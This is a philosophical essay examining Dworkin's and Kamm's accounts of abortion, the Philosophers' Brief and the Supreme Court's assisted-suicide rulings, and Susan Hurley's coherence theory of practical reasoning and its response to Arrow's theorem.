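The last column is Dworkin's own proposal. He compared the belief in life's intrinsic value to an undiscovered planet, which astronomers infer from movements they can't otherwise explain. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, illustrated the idea with an ancient redwood. Someone who cuts it down just to try out a new chainsaw does wrong even if no one else is worse off, and we need not suppose that the tree has rights. Dworkin thought that people object to abortion in a similar way, because they think ending a human life at any stage is bad in itself, whether or not the fetus has rights or interests.

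### Measuring the loss

Intrinsic value alone doesn't explain why a late abortion is worse than an early one. If we measured what a death wastes only by the number of years lost, an early abortion would be slightly worse than a late one. A baby's death would also be worse than a teenager's, but most people think the teenager's is worse. And we would have as much reason to regret contraception as abortion, since it also means that less human life is lived.

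Dworkin proposed to measure the waste partly by the investment already made in a life. Nature, or God, creates a human organism, parents and others put care and hope into it, and in time the person makes plans and forms attachments. In his view, a death is worse the more of this investment it frustrates, and less bad once the investment has largely been fulfilled, as it has for many people who die old. So a teenager's death is worse than a baby's, and an abortion becomes worse as the fetus develops.

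On this account, the two sides disagree about how much each kind of investment matters. Conservatives give more weight to natural or divine creation, and liberals to what people make of their lives. If a fetus is so deformed that the child would have only a short and very limited life, a conservative may think that even such a life redeems part of the natural investment. A liberal may think that being born adds a second waste, because the child and the family will put hope and effort into a life that is bound to end soon.

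Dworkin's account also fits the exceptions that conservatives allow. If either the woman or the fetus must die, even a strong conservative can choose to save the woman, because her death would also waste everything she has made of her life. A moderate conservative can permit abortion after rape, because forcing the woman to bear the child would further frustrate her control over her own life.

The theory does well on both fit and justification, but its fit is less impressive than it looks. Dworkin let people decide how to weigh natural against human investment, and some weighting will accommodate almost any set of exceptions. The verdict about late abortions is better evidence for the theory, because it follows from nearly any weighting.

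### From a shared value to a limit on the law

Dworkin's legal argument depends on this account of the dispute. Governments have to decide what rights people have, so if the dispute were about a fetus's right to life, a state would have to take a side. States may also protect things of intrinsic value, such as endangered species and historic buildings. But Dworkin held that a state may not restrict liberty for this purpose when all of the following are true:

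- The restriction has a special and grave effect on one group.
- The community is seriously divided about what respect for the value requires.
- People's views on that question reflect essentially religious convictions that are fundamental to their moral personality.

A ban on early abortion meets all three conditions. Dworkin also applied the principle to compulsory abortion. Many people believe that respect for life favours aborting a fetus whose life would be short and full of pain, but a law requiring women to do so would clearly be unconstitutional. The principle explains why, and it rules out the ban for the same reason. This is the same three-step argument, with compulsory abortion as the settled case.

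Dworkin accepted that states may forbid abortion in the last third of pregnancy, when the fetus may be able to feel pain and so may have interests of its own. Before then, in his view, states may encourage women to take the decision seriously.

Scanlon doubted this argument partly because ideas about justice are also central to most religions and to many people's sense of who they are, yet states enforce them. Dworkin answered that a government must decide what people owe one another but can let them decide for themselves what makes life valuable. Scanlon found this answer promising, but he was less sure that a state could treat that question as religious and still encourage people to take it seriously. He doubted, for example, that a government could run an advertising campaign about how serious it is to decide whether to believe in God.

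A more basic difficulty is that what people believe about fetuses doesn't settle what is true of them. If a woman believes that a fetus has a right to life but makes an exception for rape, Dworkin has shown at most that two of her beliefs conflict. She could resolve the conflict by rejecting the exception, as the Catholic Church does. So Dworkin also needs his separate claim that an early fetus has no interests, which the shared verdicts don't establish.

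Dworkin was also selective in trusting people's verdicts while setting aside their statement that abortion is murder. He thought people who say this are mostly expressing how strongly they object. That may be true of some of them, but he assumed it of all of them, which was convenient for his theory.

### Could a right to life explain the exceptions?

The philosopher Frances Kamm has criticized Dworkin's account in several publications, beginning in 1995. In *Ronald Dworkin on Abortion and Assisted Suicide*, Kamm (2001) questioned both his theory of intrinsic value and his claim that the abortion dispute is about different ways of valuing life. Her own work on abortion suggests another explanation of the exceptions, one that allows for the fetus being a person.

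It builds on an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). You wake up in hospital to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a violinist, who will die if you disconnect him. He is a person with a right to life, but Thomson expected readers to find it outrageous that you should have to stay connected.

Kamm (2023) makes the argument more precise in *Abortion Bans and Cruelty*. A woman has no general duty to let someone use her body just because he needs it to live. If a doctor kills the fetus to end a pregnancy, the fetus loses only the life it was getting from the use of her body, and it had no right to that use. Killing it can therefore be permissible when nothing else would end its use of her body. Kamm adds that the imposition on her must be serious. For example, if you were keeping a man alive with your money, you could stop paying, but you could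 not kill him to get the money back.

Someone could therefore believe that a fetus is a person and still accept abortion to save the woman's life. But the argument would also justify many abortions that the conservatives Dworkin describes reject. To accept abortion after rape but not after consensual sex, a person would have to add that a woman who chooses to have sex takes on a duty to support the fetus. Many opponents of abortion probably believe something like this, and if so, there is a serious alternative to Dworkin's explanation of the rape exception.

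One of Kamm's invented cases could help distinguish the two explanations. A rape produces two fetuses, one in the woman's womb and one outside it that doesn't depend on her body. Doctors can remove the first only by killing the second. Kamm says that if fetuses are persons, killing the one outside would clearly be wrong. But Dworkin suggested that some religious people permit abortion after rape partly because the conception was an offence against God, and that reason applies to both fetuses. If opponents of abortion who make an exception for rape would protect the fetus outside the womb, they are probably thinking about the use of the woman's body.

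Rights explain less well why later abortions are worse. If a fetus becomes a person at some stage, killing it before then is less serious, and Kamm considers whether a woman who could have acted earlier should lose the option of abortion. But this account makes one point in the pregnancy decisive. Scanlon agreed with Dworkin that rights can't easily explain a difference between earlier and later abortions when both occur before the fetus is conscious.

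### The Philosophers' Brief

Terminally ill patients and their doctors had challenged Washington's and New York's laws against assisted suicide, and two federal appeals courts had ruled in their favour. In December 1996 Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Robert Nozick, John Rawls, Scanlon and Thomson submitted *The Philosopher's Brief* (Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues, 1996) to the Supreme Court, asking it to uphold those rulings.

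"The Philosophers' Brief" argued mainly from two of the Supreme Court's decisions, and did not ask the judges to decide whether suicide is ever right. In Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992), the Court held that states may not ban all abortions. In Cruzan v. Missouri (1990), the parents of a young woman left in a vegetative state by a car accident wanted to end her life support. The Court let Missouri demand clear evidence of what she would have wanted, but assumed that a competent patient has a right to refuse life-saving treatment.

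The philosophers drew from these rulings the principle that people have a right to make the most important personal decisions for themselves when those decisions depend on convictions about why life has value. Casey had described such choices as "central to personal dignity and autonomy". They argued that a decision about how to die depends on these convictions as much as a decision about abortion does. They concluded that a state may check that a dying patient is competent, informed and free from pressure, but may not forbid all assistance.

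The philosophers had to reject a narrower reading of each decision. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government, suggested that the right to abortion might rest on the burden an unwanted child places on its mother. The philosophers answered that the Court had given a different reason. In Dworkin's terms, they wanted a principle that fits the Court's reasons as well as its results.

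The states argued that Cruzan protects only a right to keep unwanted treatment out of one's body. Dworkin and colleagues replied that Cruzan must rest on a deeper right, because the Court had sometimes let states override the right against bodily intrusion. It had let them take blood from a suspected drunk driver and require vaccination against smallpox.

This last step is weak because the decisions about blood tests and vaccines show only that the right against intrusion has limits. The right could still be strong enough to protect a patient from being kept on a machine for years, which is a much greater intrusion than an injection and doesn't protect the public from drunk drivers or disease.

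### Killing and letting die

The states had another way to limit Cruzan. They argued that a doctor who ends life support lets the patient die, while a doctor who prescribes lethal pills takes part in killing him. The philosophers tested this distinction on patients who want to live:

- A doctor may give a scarce organ to one patient although another will die without it.
- A doctor may not kill a patient in order to use his organs.
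- A doctor may not let an injured patient bleed to death in order to use his organs.

A doctor who watches his patient bleed to death only lets him die, but this is as bad as killing him. The philosophers concluded that a doctor violates a patient's rights by acting, or failing to act, in a way designed to cause death against the patient's wishes. If the patient wants to die, this objection does not apply, and it does not matter whether the doctor turns off a respirator or prescribes lethal pills. They accepted one difference between these acts. A patient can insist that doctors remove a machine from his body, but he has a right to help in ending his life only from a doctor who is willing to give it.

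The Solicitor General worried about mistaken diagnoses, treatable depression and pressure from relatives. The philosophers replied that the same dangers exist when patients refuse life support, and that states handle them there with safeguards. For example, Nevada's highest court had required two doctors not involved in the patient's care to examine him first.

After The New York Review of Books published the brief, a social worker wrote to object that many elderly people already feared becoming a burden, and that legal assisted suicide would add to the pressure on them. Patients may refuse life support despite similar dangers, so such dangers don't automatically justify a ban. But they could be greater with assisted suicide, because many patients who could ask for pills do not depend on a machine.

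### The Supreme Court's narrower principle

In June 1997 all nine justices voted to uphold the bans, leaving Casey and Cruzan in place. In Washington v. Glucksberg, Chief Justice William Rehnquist traced the right assumed in Cruzan to the old common-law rule that treating people without their consent is battery. He denied that Casey protects every important and personal decision. He looked to history to determine which decisions the Constitution protects, and found that American law had long condemned assisted suicide. He noted that Washington's first territorial legislature outlawed assisted suicide in 1854, in a part of the opinion reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Right to Die*.

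The challengers in the New York case, *Vacco v. Quill*, made an equality argument. Because a dying patient on life support could hasten his death by having doctors remove it, they argued that the state should give other dying patients a comparable choice. Rehnquist answered that a patient who refuses treatment dies of his disease, while a patient who takes lethal pills dies from the pills. The U.S. Supreme Court also accepted that New York had good reasons to treat the two acts differently, including protecting vulnerable patients and preserving doctors' role as healers.

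Both readings fit Cruzan. The philosophers' principle also covers Casey, whereas the Court needed separate grounds for the rights to refuse treatment and to have an abortion. Dworkin would have counted that in favour of the broader principle. He would also have objected to letting history decide. As David Brink explains in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015), Dworkin thought that the due process and equal protection clauses state abstract moral ideas, and that judges must look for the best understanding of them. In 1896 the Court ruled that separate facilities for black and white people could satisfy equal protection, and in 1954 it ruled that separate schools could not. A judge who relied only on tradition would have struggled to reach the 1954 decision.

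Still, the Court had reason to be cautious, because a principle as broad as the philosophers' gives judges much freedom to add new rights. Almost any serious choice can be described as personal and important.

In Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization (2022), the Court overruled Casey along with Roe v. Wade. It relied heavily on the historical test from Glucksberg, which it had earlier used to limit what followed from Casey.

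### Kamm's reply to the brief

In *A Right to Choose Death?* (1997), Kamm agreed that assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, but thought the philosophers had argued for it badly. Suppose a doctor can perform a transplant only by using a chemical that he knows will seep into the next room and kill another patient. He may not go ahead, even though he doesn't intend that death. But he may give a scarce organ to one patient and let another die. In both cases he foresees a death without intending it, so the difference seems to be that using the chemical is a killing. This is a good counterexample to the claim that only the intention to cause death matters.

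The difference can also matter when a patient wants to die. A competent patient may refuse a treatment that would cure him, even if dying is against his interests, because the alternative is to force the treatment on him. If he asks for lethal pills instead, a doctor can refuse without forcing anything on him, and sometimes should. The right to refuse treatment therefore covers more people than any plausible right to assistance in dying. "The Philosophers' Brief" left open whether states could forbid doctors to help patients die if they are not terminally ill.

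Nagel later considered a similar point in a review of *Assisted Death* for the London Review of Books. Doctors may have a duty to stop treatment without having a duty to help someone die, but it doesn't follow that helping is wrong when the patient wants to die and would be better off. That is a reasonable moral answer for patients like those in the two court cases, but it doesn't fix the legal argument. If Cruzan protects people only from forced treatment, it doesn't give anyone a constitutional right to lethal pills.

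Kamm offered a different argument for assisted suicide, which assumes that the patient consents:

1. A doctor may give a dying patient morphine for severe pain even if it will hasten his death, because death can be a lesser evil than the pain.
2. A doctor may intentionally cause other lesser evils for a patient's greater good, as when she amputates a leg to save his life.
3. So when death is the lesser evil, a doctor may sometimes intend it in order to end the pain.

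This argument also starts from widely shared verdicts, but without treating killing and letting die as equivalent. Kamm also uses it to limit which reasons justify assisted suicide. For each reason, she asks whether we would accept a drug that served the same purpose but quickly killed the patient as a side effect. If we would not let a patient choose such a drug over a safer one to save money, we should not help him die to save money either.

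A critic can accept the verdicts about morphine and amputation and still say that death is different. Kamm considers a version of this objection drawn from Immanuel Kant, that someone who ends his life to escape pain treats himself as a mere means. She replies that pain can take over a person's whole life, and that he may then choose death without undervaluing what it is to be a person. The shared verdicts don't establish this, because they concern deaths that nobody intends and injuries that the patient survives. Kamm has to judge directly that a life can become bad enough for ending it to be a legitimate aim.

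The brief also depended on a judgment of this kind. The agreed cases were enough to discredit the principle that letting a patient die is always better than killing him. But even if everyone in the dispute accepted Cruzan, they would still have to decide whether forced treatment is wrong because it invades a patient's body or because it overrides his convictions about how to die.

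## Hurley on how conflicting reasons fit together

Protecting a patient's body and respecting his convictions are both good reasons not to force treatment on him. Susan Hurley built her theory of practical reasoning around working out how such reasons relate when they support different decisions. She wrote about deliberation and coherence in her Oxford thesis, *Practical reason* (1983), set out the full theory in her book *Natural Reasons* (1989), and applied it to law in an article, "Coherence, Hypothetical Cases, and Precedent" (1990).

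### What "ought" means

A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act but can be outweighed. If telling a secret would save a life, that is a pro tanto reason to tell it, and the betrayal is a pro tanto reason not to. An all-things-considered judgment is a verdict on what to do that takes every relevant reason into account.

Hurley thought that getting from the reasons to the verdict was more like building a theory than like weighing, which is how people usually describe it. When a doctor is deciding whether to tell a secret, for example, the specific values at stake might include kindness, fairness and loyalty. On Hurley's account, someone who judges that the doctor ought, all things considered, to tell is claiming that the best theory of how those values relate to one another favours telling.

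The doctor is making a claim about whichever theory is best, and she can do this without knowing the theory, much as someone who says that a bridge will hold is making a claim about what the correct physics implies. So she can be sincere and consistent and still be wrong. Two doctors who reach opposite verdicts can also be disagreeing about the same thing, because both are making claims about the best theory of the same values.

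Hurley gives coherence a larger role than it had in the three-step argument from settled cases, where a principle's accounting for shared verdicts is evidence for the principle. For Hurley, a judgment about what someone ought to do is a judgment about how an act relates to a coherent account of our values.

An obvious objection is that a person could accept that the best theory favours an act and still wonder whether she ought to do it. Often she is only wondering whether the theory is the best one, and Hurley's account allows for that doubt. But someone who believes that we ought to do whatever God commands, however badly the commands fit with kindness and fairness, thinks Hurley is wrong about what "ought" depends on. Hurley has to use her account of moral concepts to answer him.

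### Why "right" does not come first

Philosophers call some evaluative words thin and others thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "right", "bad" and "ought" among the thin words and "kind", "selfish" and "cruel" among the thick ones. You learn much more about what happened from hearing that someone did something cruel than from hearing that they did something bad.

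Hurley called the view that thin concepts such as "right" come first "centralism". On this view, we could understand "right" completely without having the concepts of kindness or fairness, and we would then explain kindness as one of the ways in which an act can be right. Hurley rejected this and called her own position non-centralism. She thought thin and thick concepts depend on each other. Thick concepts such as kindness don't come first either, since no list of them would let us do without "right".

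Her argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson, two philosophers who asked what it takes for one person to understand another's words. Suppose explorers meet a people who use a certain word when they urge each other to act, and the explorers translate it as "ought". The explorers then discover that these people apply the word only to acts done while facing north, and never connect it with harm, help, promises, fairness or anything else we would recognise as a reason. The explorers should probably conclude that they have mistranslated the word, rather than that these people have very strange moral views.

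If this is right, a word means "ought" partly because of its connections with specific reasons. Two people then have to agree about many reasons before they can have a moral disagreement. Some settled cases help to fix what the disagreement is about, so they are more than a record of popular opinion. The man who says that only God's commands matter can still be making a moral claim, but if he says that "ought" has nothing to do with cruelty or fairness, it becomes doubtful what he means by the word.

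The argument shows only that anyone who uses "ought" must connect it with some recognisable reasons, not which ones. A society can attach great importance to family honour and think that a daughter who marries for love has stained it. We have no trouble translating that society's word for "ought", yet we think the society is badly mistaken. Hurley can say that the best theory of the society's values would make honour give way to kindness, but that depends on the society having enough other values to outweigh honour.

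Non-centralism also doesn't refute utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise welfare and that kindness is valuable only when it helps to do that. But it does mean that utilitarians can't defend their view just by defining "right" as "maximises welfare". Their view is one theory of how kindness, fairness and other values are related, and they have to defend it against rival theories by its results in particular cases.

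The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains why many ethicists became interested in such concepts in the later twentieth century. Consequentialists and deontologists were arguing about "good" and "right", while other philosophers denied that these words correspond to any property in the world. A thick concept is a better candidate for corresponding to a real property, because it describes as well as evaluates. It is easier to believe that cruelty is a real feature of an act than that wrongness is, at least when we consider wrongness apart from cruelty, unfairness and everything else that makes an act wrong.

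### From conflict to verdict

If a judgment about what we ought to do is about the best theory of our values, we can deliberate roughly as scientists develop a theory. We identify the reasons that conflict in the case at hand and gather settled cases in which the same reasons conflict. Then we form hypotheses about when each reason prevails, test them on further cases, and apply the best one to the original case.

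When a patient forbids her doctor to tell the patient's brother about a hereditary disease, confidentiality conflicts with the prevention of harm. The prevention of harm prevails in the settled case of the patient who means to kill someone, and confidentiality prevails in the settled cases of the employer and the curious neighbour. Principle A requires that a breach be necessary to prevent serious harm to an identifiable person. Principle B also requires that the patient be the source of the danger. Both principles fit all three settled cases.

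Hurley's procedure lets us look for further cases, real or invented, before we choose between principles A and B on their moral appeal. The useful cases are those where A and B imply different verdicts but people agree on which verdict is right.

Suppose a patient has carbon monoxide poisoning from his landlord's faulty boiler, and the fumes are also reaching the flat upstairs. He forbids the doctor to tell anyone, because he is not supposed to be living there. Nobody has surveyed opinion on this case, but I doubt many people would object if the doctor warned the neighbour. Principle B forbids the warning, since the patient is not the source of the danger.

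Principle A has trouble with a different case. A patient is the only known match for a stranger who will die without a bone marrow transplant, and he has refused to donate. The doctor could give his name to the stranger's family, who would plead with him until he gave in. If nothing else would save the stranger, Principle A permits the doctor to give them the name. Most people would probably consider that a serious betrayal.

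So each principle fails one test, and we need a new hypothesis. Principle C allows a doctor to breach confidence when she must do so to warn someone that they are in serious danger.

| May the doctor disclose? | Likely shared verdict | Principle A | Principle B | Principle C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a person the patient threatens to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To the patient's employer | No | No | No | No |
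| To the neighbour above the faulty boiler | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| To the family of the stranger who needs bone marrow | No | Yes | No | No |
| To the brother | None | Yes | No | Yes |

Principle C also has a reasonable explanation. A warning gives a person information about his own situation that he can use to protect himself, whereas the doctor who names the donor uses a patient's secret to put pressure on that patient. C is therefore more than a summary of the verdicts, and it favours telling the brother.

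A defender of B can still object that the doctor can warn the neighbour about the boiler without mentioning her patient, whereas the brother will know at once whose disease she means. We can test this by changing the case so that only one person lives downstairs and the neighbour is bound to guess who the patient is. The doctor still seems entitled to warn her. The defender might then point out that the neighbour can leave the building, while the brother has to live with what he learns, and some people would prefer not to know. That introduces a value that was not on the original list, so we have to look for settled cases about unwelcome knowledge.

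We may run out of cases that people agree on, so the procedure cannot guarantee a verdict. But it can rule out principles that looked as good as any other, and it can show people who still disagree exactly what they disagree about.

### What invented cases add to precedents

Courts follow an earlier decision as a precedent when the new case is the same in the relevant respects, and reason by analogy when it is only similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists the question of what makes two cases the same or similar among the main puzzles. Hurley's procedure suggests an answer to part of this question. A case is relevant to the doctor's decision if the same values conflict in it, whether or not it involves medicine. A case about a priest or a lawyer who hears of a planned murder might help her more than another case about medical records.

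Real cases are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. If one court lets a doctor give a warning and another does not, the reason might be the seriousness of the danger, its source, or the way the doctor went about it. With an invented case we can change one feature and keep the others the same, as we did with the neighbour who is bound to guess. Lawyers do this too. Bench-Capon (2023), in *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, recalls an early paper by Edwina Rissland, who treated hypothetical cases as an important part of legal reasoning and a way to explore doctrines.

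Invented cases can also fill gaps in precedent, which exists only where someone was harmed, sued and did not settle. No court may ever have considered a doctor who names a marrow donor, perhaps because hardly any doctor would do it. The procedure needs evidence from cases like this, which everyone finds too obvious to take to court.

Hypothetical cases also help with a problem about timing. The legal theorist Kenneth Kress argued in 1984 that theories like Dworkin's make the law retroactive. On these theories, a person's rights depend on the principles that best fit the decisions already made. If courts decide other cases between her accident and her trial, the best principles may change, and she may lose a right she had on the day of the accident. Hypothetical cases make this less likely. If the theory already had to fit the verdict everyone would give on a case, it hardly matters when a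 court decides it. The problem remains for decisions that surprise people.

Hypothetical cases lack the authority of precedents. If we come to doubt our verdict about a hypothetical boiler, that verdict no longer counts. Hypothetical cases are therefore better evidence than precedents of how our values are related, but they are useless for settling disagreements.

Rawls excluded hypothetical cases from his 1951 procedure, and there is some reason for caution about them. The person who invents a case can choose details that lead to the verdict he wants. The marrow example would seem different if the stranger were a child and the patient had refused out of spite. A verdict should count for little if it depends on how the case is described, and the best way to check this is to let an opponent change the details.

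### A vote among three values

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, traces the comparison between a person with several values and a society with several members to Plato's *Republic*. The comparison creates a difficulty for Hurley, because a famous proof shows that there is no acceptable method for combining the rankings of several people. If the proof also applies to values, there may be no coherent theory of how they fit together.

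Suppose the doctor has three options. She can stay silent (A), invite the brother for a supposedly routine blood test that will detect the disease (B), or tell him the truth (C). These letters now stand for options, not principles.

Confidentiality favours silence, then the pretext, then the truth, because the pretext reveals less than the truth. If the brother is likely to avoid a test once he knows what it is for, preventing harm favours the pretext, then the truth, then silence. Honesty favours the truth, then silence, then the pretext.

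| Value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A: silence | B: pretext | C: truth |
| Prevention of harm | B: pretext | C: truth | A: silence |
| Honesty | C: truth | A: silence | B: pretext |

If each value has one vote, silence beats the pretext by two to one, because confidentiality and honesty both favour silence. The pretext beats the truth, and the truth beats silence, by the same margin. Whichever option the doctor considers, a majority of the values favour another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

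People's preferences do sometimes form cycles like this, as they did in experiments Kenneth May discussed in 1954, where people compared options two at a time. He suggested that they preferred whichever option was better by more of their criteria.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. He set conditions that a method for combining individual rankings into one overall ranking might have to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them in what is now their standard form:

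- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no individual whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.
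- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. To apply the theorem to ethics, we replace the individuals with values. The conditions still look reasonable. For example, a theory should not let one value decide every question, and if telling the truth is better than silence by every value, the doctor should not stay silent.

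### Values cannot change their minds

Hurley replied to this argument in her 1985 paper "Supervenience and the Possibility of Coherence". She denied that the first condition makes sense for values. A voter who prefers Labour to the Conservatives could have preferred the Conservatives, so a voting system has to handle either preference. But a moral criterion can rank given options in only one way and cannot, in her words, "change its mind" about them.

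This is because an act cannot become more or less honest while everything else about it stays the same. Philosophers say that moral properties supervene on other properties. If the doctor's pretext is less honest than her silence, it would be less honest in any situation with exactly the same facts. If we change the facts, for example by supposing that the brother has asked her not to tell him what the test is for, we are considering a different option.

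With three values and three options, there are 2,197 possible combinations of rankings, counting ties. Unrestricted domain requires a method that can handle all of them. On Hurley's view, a theory of the doctor's choice needs to handle only one, because the others could never arise for these options. Arrow's proof relies on a wide range of combinations, so it does not apply here.

One could resist this by appealing to Arrow's reason for the condition, which was that he wanted a method we could choose before we knew what people preferred. The doctor may also be uncertain about how honesty ranks her options, even if the rankings are fixed. She might wonder, for example, whether silence is less dishonest than a pretext.

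The point is fair, but it doesn't restore the full difficulty. Voters need a method in advance, partly because nobody should be able to choose one after seeing the votes. The doctor has no similar reason to settle how values combine before she finds out what each one favours. She can think about honesty first and the conflict afterwards, and go back to either.

The economist Serge Kolm gave another reason to consider many combinations, which Okasha (2015) cites in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. Even if we know what everyone prefers, to justify our choice we may need to ask what we would have chosen had they preferred something else. In Hurley's procedure, we ask a similar question about hypothetical cases. We can ask what the doctor should do if the brother had agreed to the pretext, though not what she should do if the same pretext were honest.

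That suggests a stronger objection. Hurley wants hypotheses that apply to many cases, and across those cases the values will rank the options in many different ways. If we treated A, B and C as labels for whatever options a person has, the labels would receive every combination of rankings, and unrestricted domain would look reasonable again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2014 entry warns that this is not the standard way to read Arrow's conditions. This reading makes the independence condition much harder to accept, because the condition now requires the same verdict on different pairs of options in different cases, so long as the values divide over them in the same way. The standard version compares the same two options under different rankings.

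### When the same conflict deserves a different verdict

Another group of theorems makes the same demand explicitly. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved results like Arrow's that use only one combination of rankings. The objection that a value's ranking can't change therefore doesn't apply to these theorems. They replace independence with a condition called single-profile neutrality. If the individuals divide over one pair of options exactly as they divide over another pair, the overall ranking must treat the two pairs alike.

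The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, revised in 2025, uses an example to explain what is wrong with this kind of condition. Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor. If we take a little from Peter and give it to Paul, Paul is pleased and Peter objects. If Peter is poor and Paul is rich, they react to the transfer in the same way. Neutrality therefore requires us to judge the two transfers alike, although one takes from the rich to help the poor and the other does the opposite.

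In the moral case, the condition would make Hurley's project impossible. When a patient threatens to kill someone, the prevention of harm favours a warning and confidentiality favours silence. When a patient has a cold, the prevention of harm slightly favours warning the friend he is about to visit, and confidentiality again favours silence. Each value favours the same option in both cases, so neutrality requires the same verdict. Confidentiality must then either always prevail over the prevention of harm or never do so. Since nearly everyone thinks it prevails in some cases and gives way in others, we have good reason to reject the condition.

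This shows that the doctor may use information that a majority vote leaves out, but not that a good theory exists. The three values still form a cycle over silence, the pretext and the truth, so majority voting gives her no answer. She might decide that the pretext is the worst option, because it tests the brother without his consent, and then choose the truth over silence for the reasons we found in the cases about warnings.

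The doctor's final ranking would be the truth, then silence, then the pretext, which is the same ranking that honesty alone gives. This makes honesty a "dictator" only in a harmless sense, because we are looking at a single case. Aanund Hylland pointed out that when we consider only one set of preferences, a "dictator" may just be someone who was on the winning side every time. The doctor reached her ranking by thinking about consent and warnings, and in another case honesty might be outweighed.

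### How much is a secret worth?

A defender of the neutrality condition could say that the example of the cold is unfair, because a death is so much worse than a cold. Rankings leave out how much is at stake. If we include that information, perhaps a formula can combine the values after all.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape Arrow's result. We also have to be able to compare one person's preferences with another's. Something similar should hold for values. Knowing that one disclosure prevents twice as much harm as another doesn't help unless we can also compare harm with breaches of confidence.

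We can make the comparison without a common unit. Okasha makes this point about scientific theories, which scientists judge by criteria such as simplicity and fit with the data. If each criterion is measured on a scale with a true zero, as weight is, we can say, for example, that moving from one theory to another gains a larger percentage in simplicity than it loses in fit. If the scales also have no negative values, such comparisons are enough to avoid Arrow's result.

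Moral values probably don't all have scales of that kind. We might count the lives a warning would save, but we can hardly say one betrayal is 40 per cent worse than another. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, examine what happens when the things we want to combine have different sorts of scale. Some scales allow only a ranking. Others, like Celsius, also allow us to compare the sizes of differences, and others have a true zero as well.

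We could deal with such a mixture by reducing everything to rankings, but that throws away information about how many lives are at stake. We could instead assign numbers to the merely ranked values, perhaps by counting how many options each option beats, but those numbers would be arbitrary. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that no method of combining different sorts of scale meets a set of plausible conditions. Hedden and Nebel reply that her theorem depends on too strict a view of how the type of scale limits what we may do with the measurements. They offer no formula of their own and suspect that no single method suits every concept.

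Dworkin faces the same problem, since his best interpretation of the law has to balance fit with moral appeal. Hedden and Nebel mention both him and Hurley, whom they describe as having applied voting theory to conflicts of value. Neither Dworkin nor Hurley tried to give a formula for the balance.

Hurley can do without a scale more easily than most. Her hypotheses are about the circumstances in which one value gives way to another, and these need not be quantities. Principle C, the rule about warnings, distinguishes disclosures that warn someone of a danger to him from disclosures that put pressure on the patient. A critic could say that this just adds another value, respect for the patient's own choices, which needs a scale too. Perhaps it does, but we don't have to agree on how to measure respect before we can agree that the doctor may not name the marrow donor.

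### Choosing the best theory

Arrow's theorem might still be a problem for choosing the best theory of our values, which Hurley's account of "ought" refers to. Theories can be better or worse in several ways. One may fit more of the settled cases while another is simpler or covers more areas of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal theorists Robert Alexy and Aleksander Peczenik proposed ten criteria just for how coherent a set of propositions is. These include the number and strength of the connections between the propositions, their generality, and how many cases they cover. Alexy and Peczenik seem to have assumed that we can always weigh these criteria and find the most coherent set, but they didn't show it.

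Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem threatens this kind of choice in science. Morreau (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, gave an answer very like Hurley's. If one theory is simpler than another, it could not have been less simple and still been the same theory. Morreau called criteria like simplicity rigid, and concluded that scientists don't need a method that can handle every possible combination of rankings. Okasha thought the claim about simplicity "seems quite right, at first blush".

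Morreau thought that some criteria are not rigid. Different observations could have favoured a different theory, so the ranking of theories by their fit with the data could have been different. The ranking of moral theories by their fit with shared verdicts could also have been different, since people might have agreed about other things. Hurley's answer therefore works better for kindness and honesty than for the criteria by which we choose a theory about them. But one rigid criterion is enough to rule out some combinations of rankings, and a method that only has to handle the remaining combinations may be possible even where one that handles every combination is not.

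I think the more ordinary difficulty is the more serious one. Two theories might fit the settled cases about equally well, each better in some respect, with neither best overall. Hurley's definition would then leave it unclear what the doctor ought to do, even if no theorem rules out a good method of choice.

### Why a doctor should care about coherence

Dworkin and Hurley both thought a person should decide a hard case by finding the principles that make the best sense of the settled ones, but they gave different reasons. For Dworkin, the law has to justify the state's use of force against people. In *Law's Empire* he argued that it can do this best in a community whose members accept that common principles govern their rights and responsibilities. Judges should treat the law as coherent because they speak for such a community.

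Hurley's reason applies beyond courts. Anyone who has to act on conflicting reasons needs a view of how those reasons are related, whether or not she has power over other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hurley started from a coherentist account of practical reasoning in general and worked out what followed for law.

This makes Hurley's theory a better guide for the doctor than Dworkin's, because his strongest arguments apply to officials. On Hurley's account, the doctor needs coherence simply because she is trying to work out what she ought to do.

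It also gives Hurley an answer to Joseph Raz, who asked defenders of coherence in law why a judge should ever pass over the morally best decision for one that fits better with the rest of the law. Outside the law, Hurley can deny that this choice arises. If the morally best decision is the one that the best theory of our values favours, giving up coherence cannot lead to a morally better decision.

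The question is harder for Hurley in law, because some settled decisions may be bad and might have no place in the best theory of kindness and fairness. Dworkin could say that a judge owes it to the people before her to respect what the community has already decided, even when she would have decided differently. Raz offered a more practical reason for respecting past decisions. A court can change only the part of the law that comes before it, so improving one rule may put it in conflict with related rules, while a legislature can replace them all at once.

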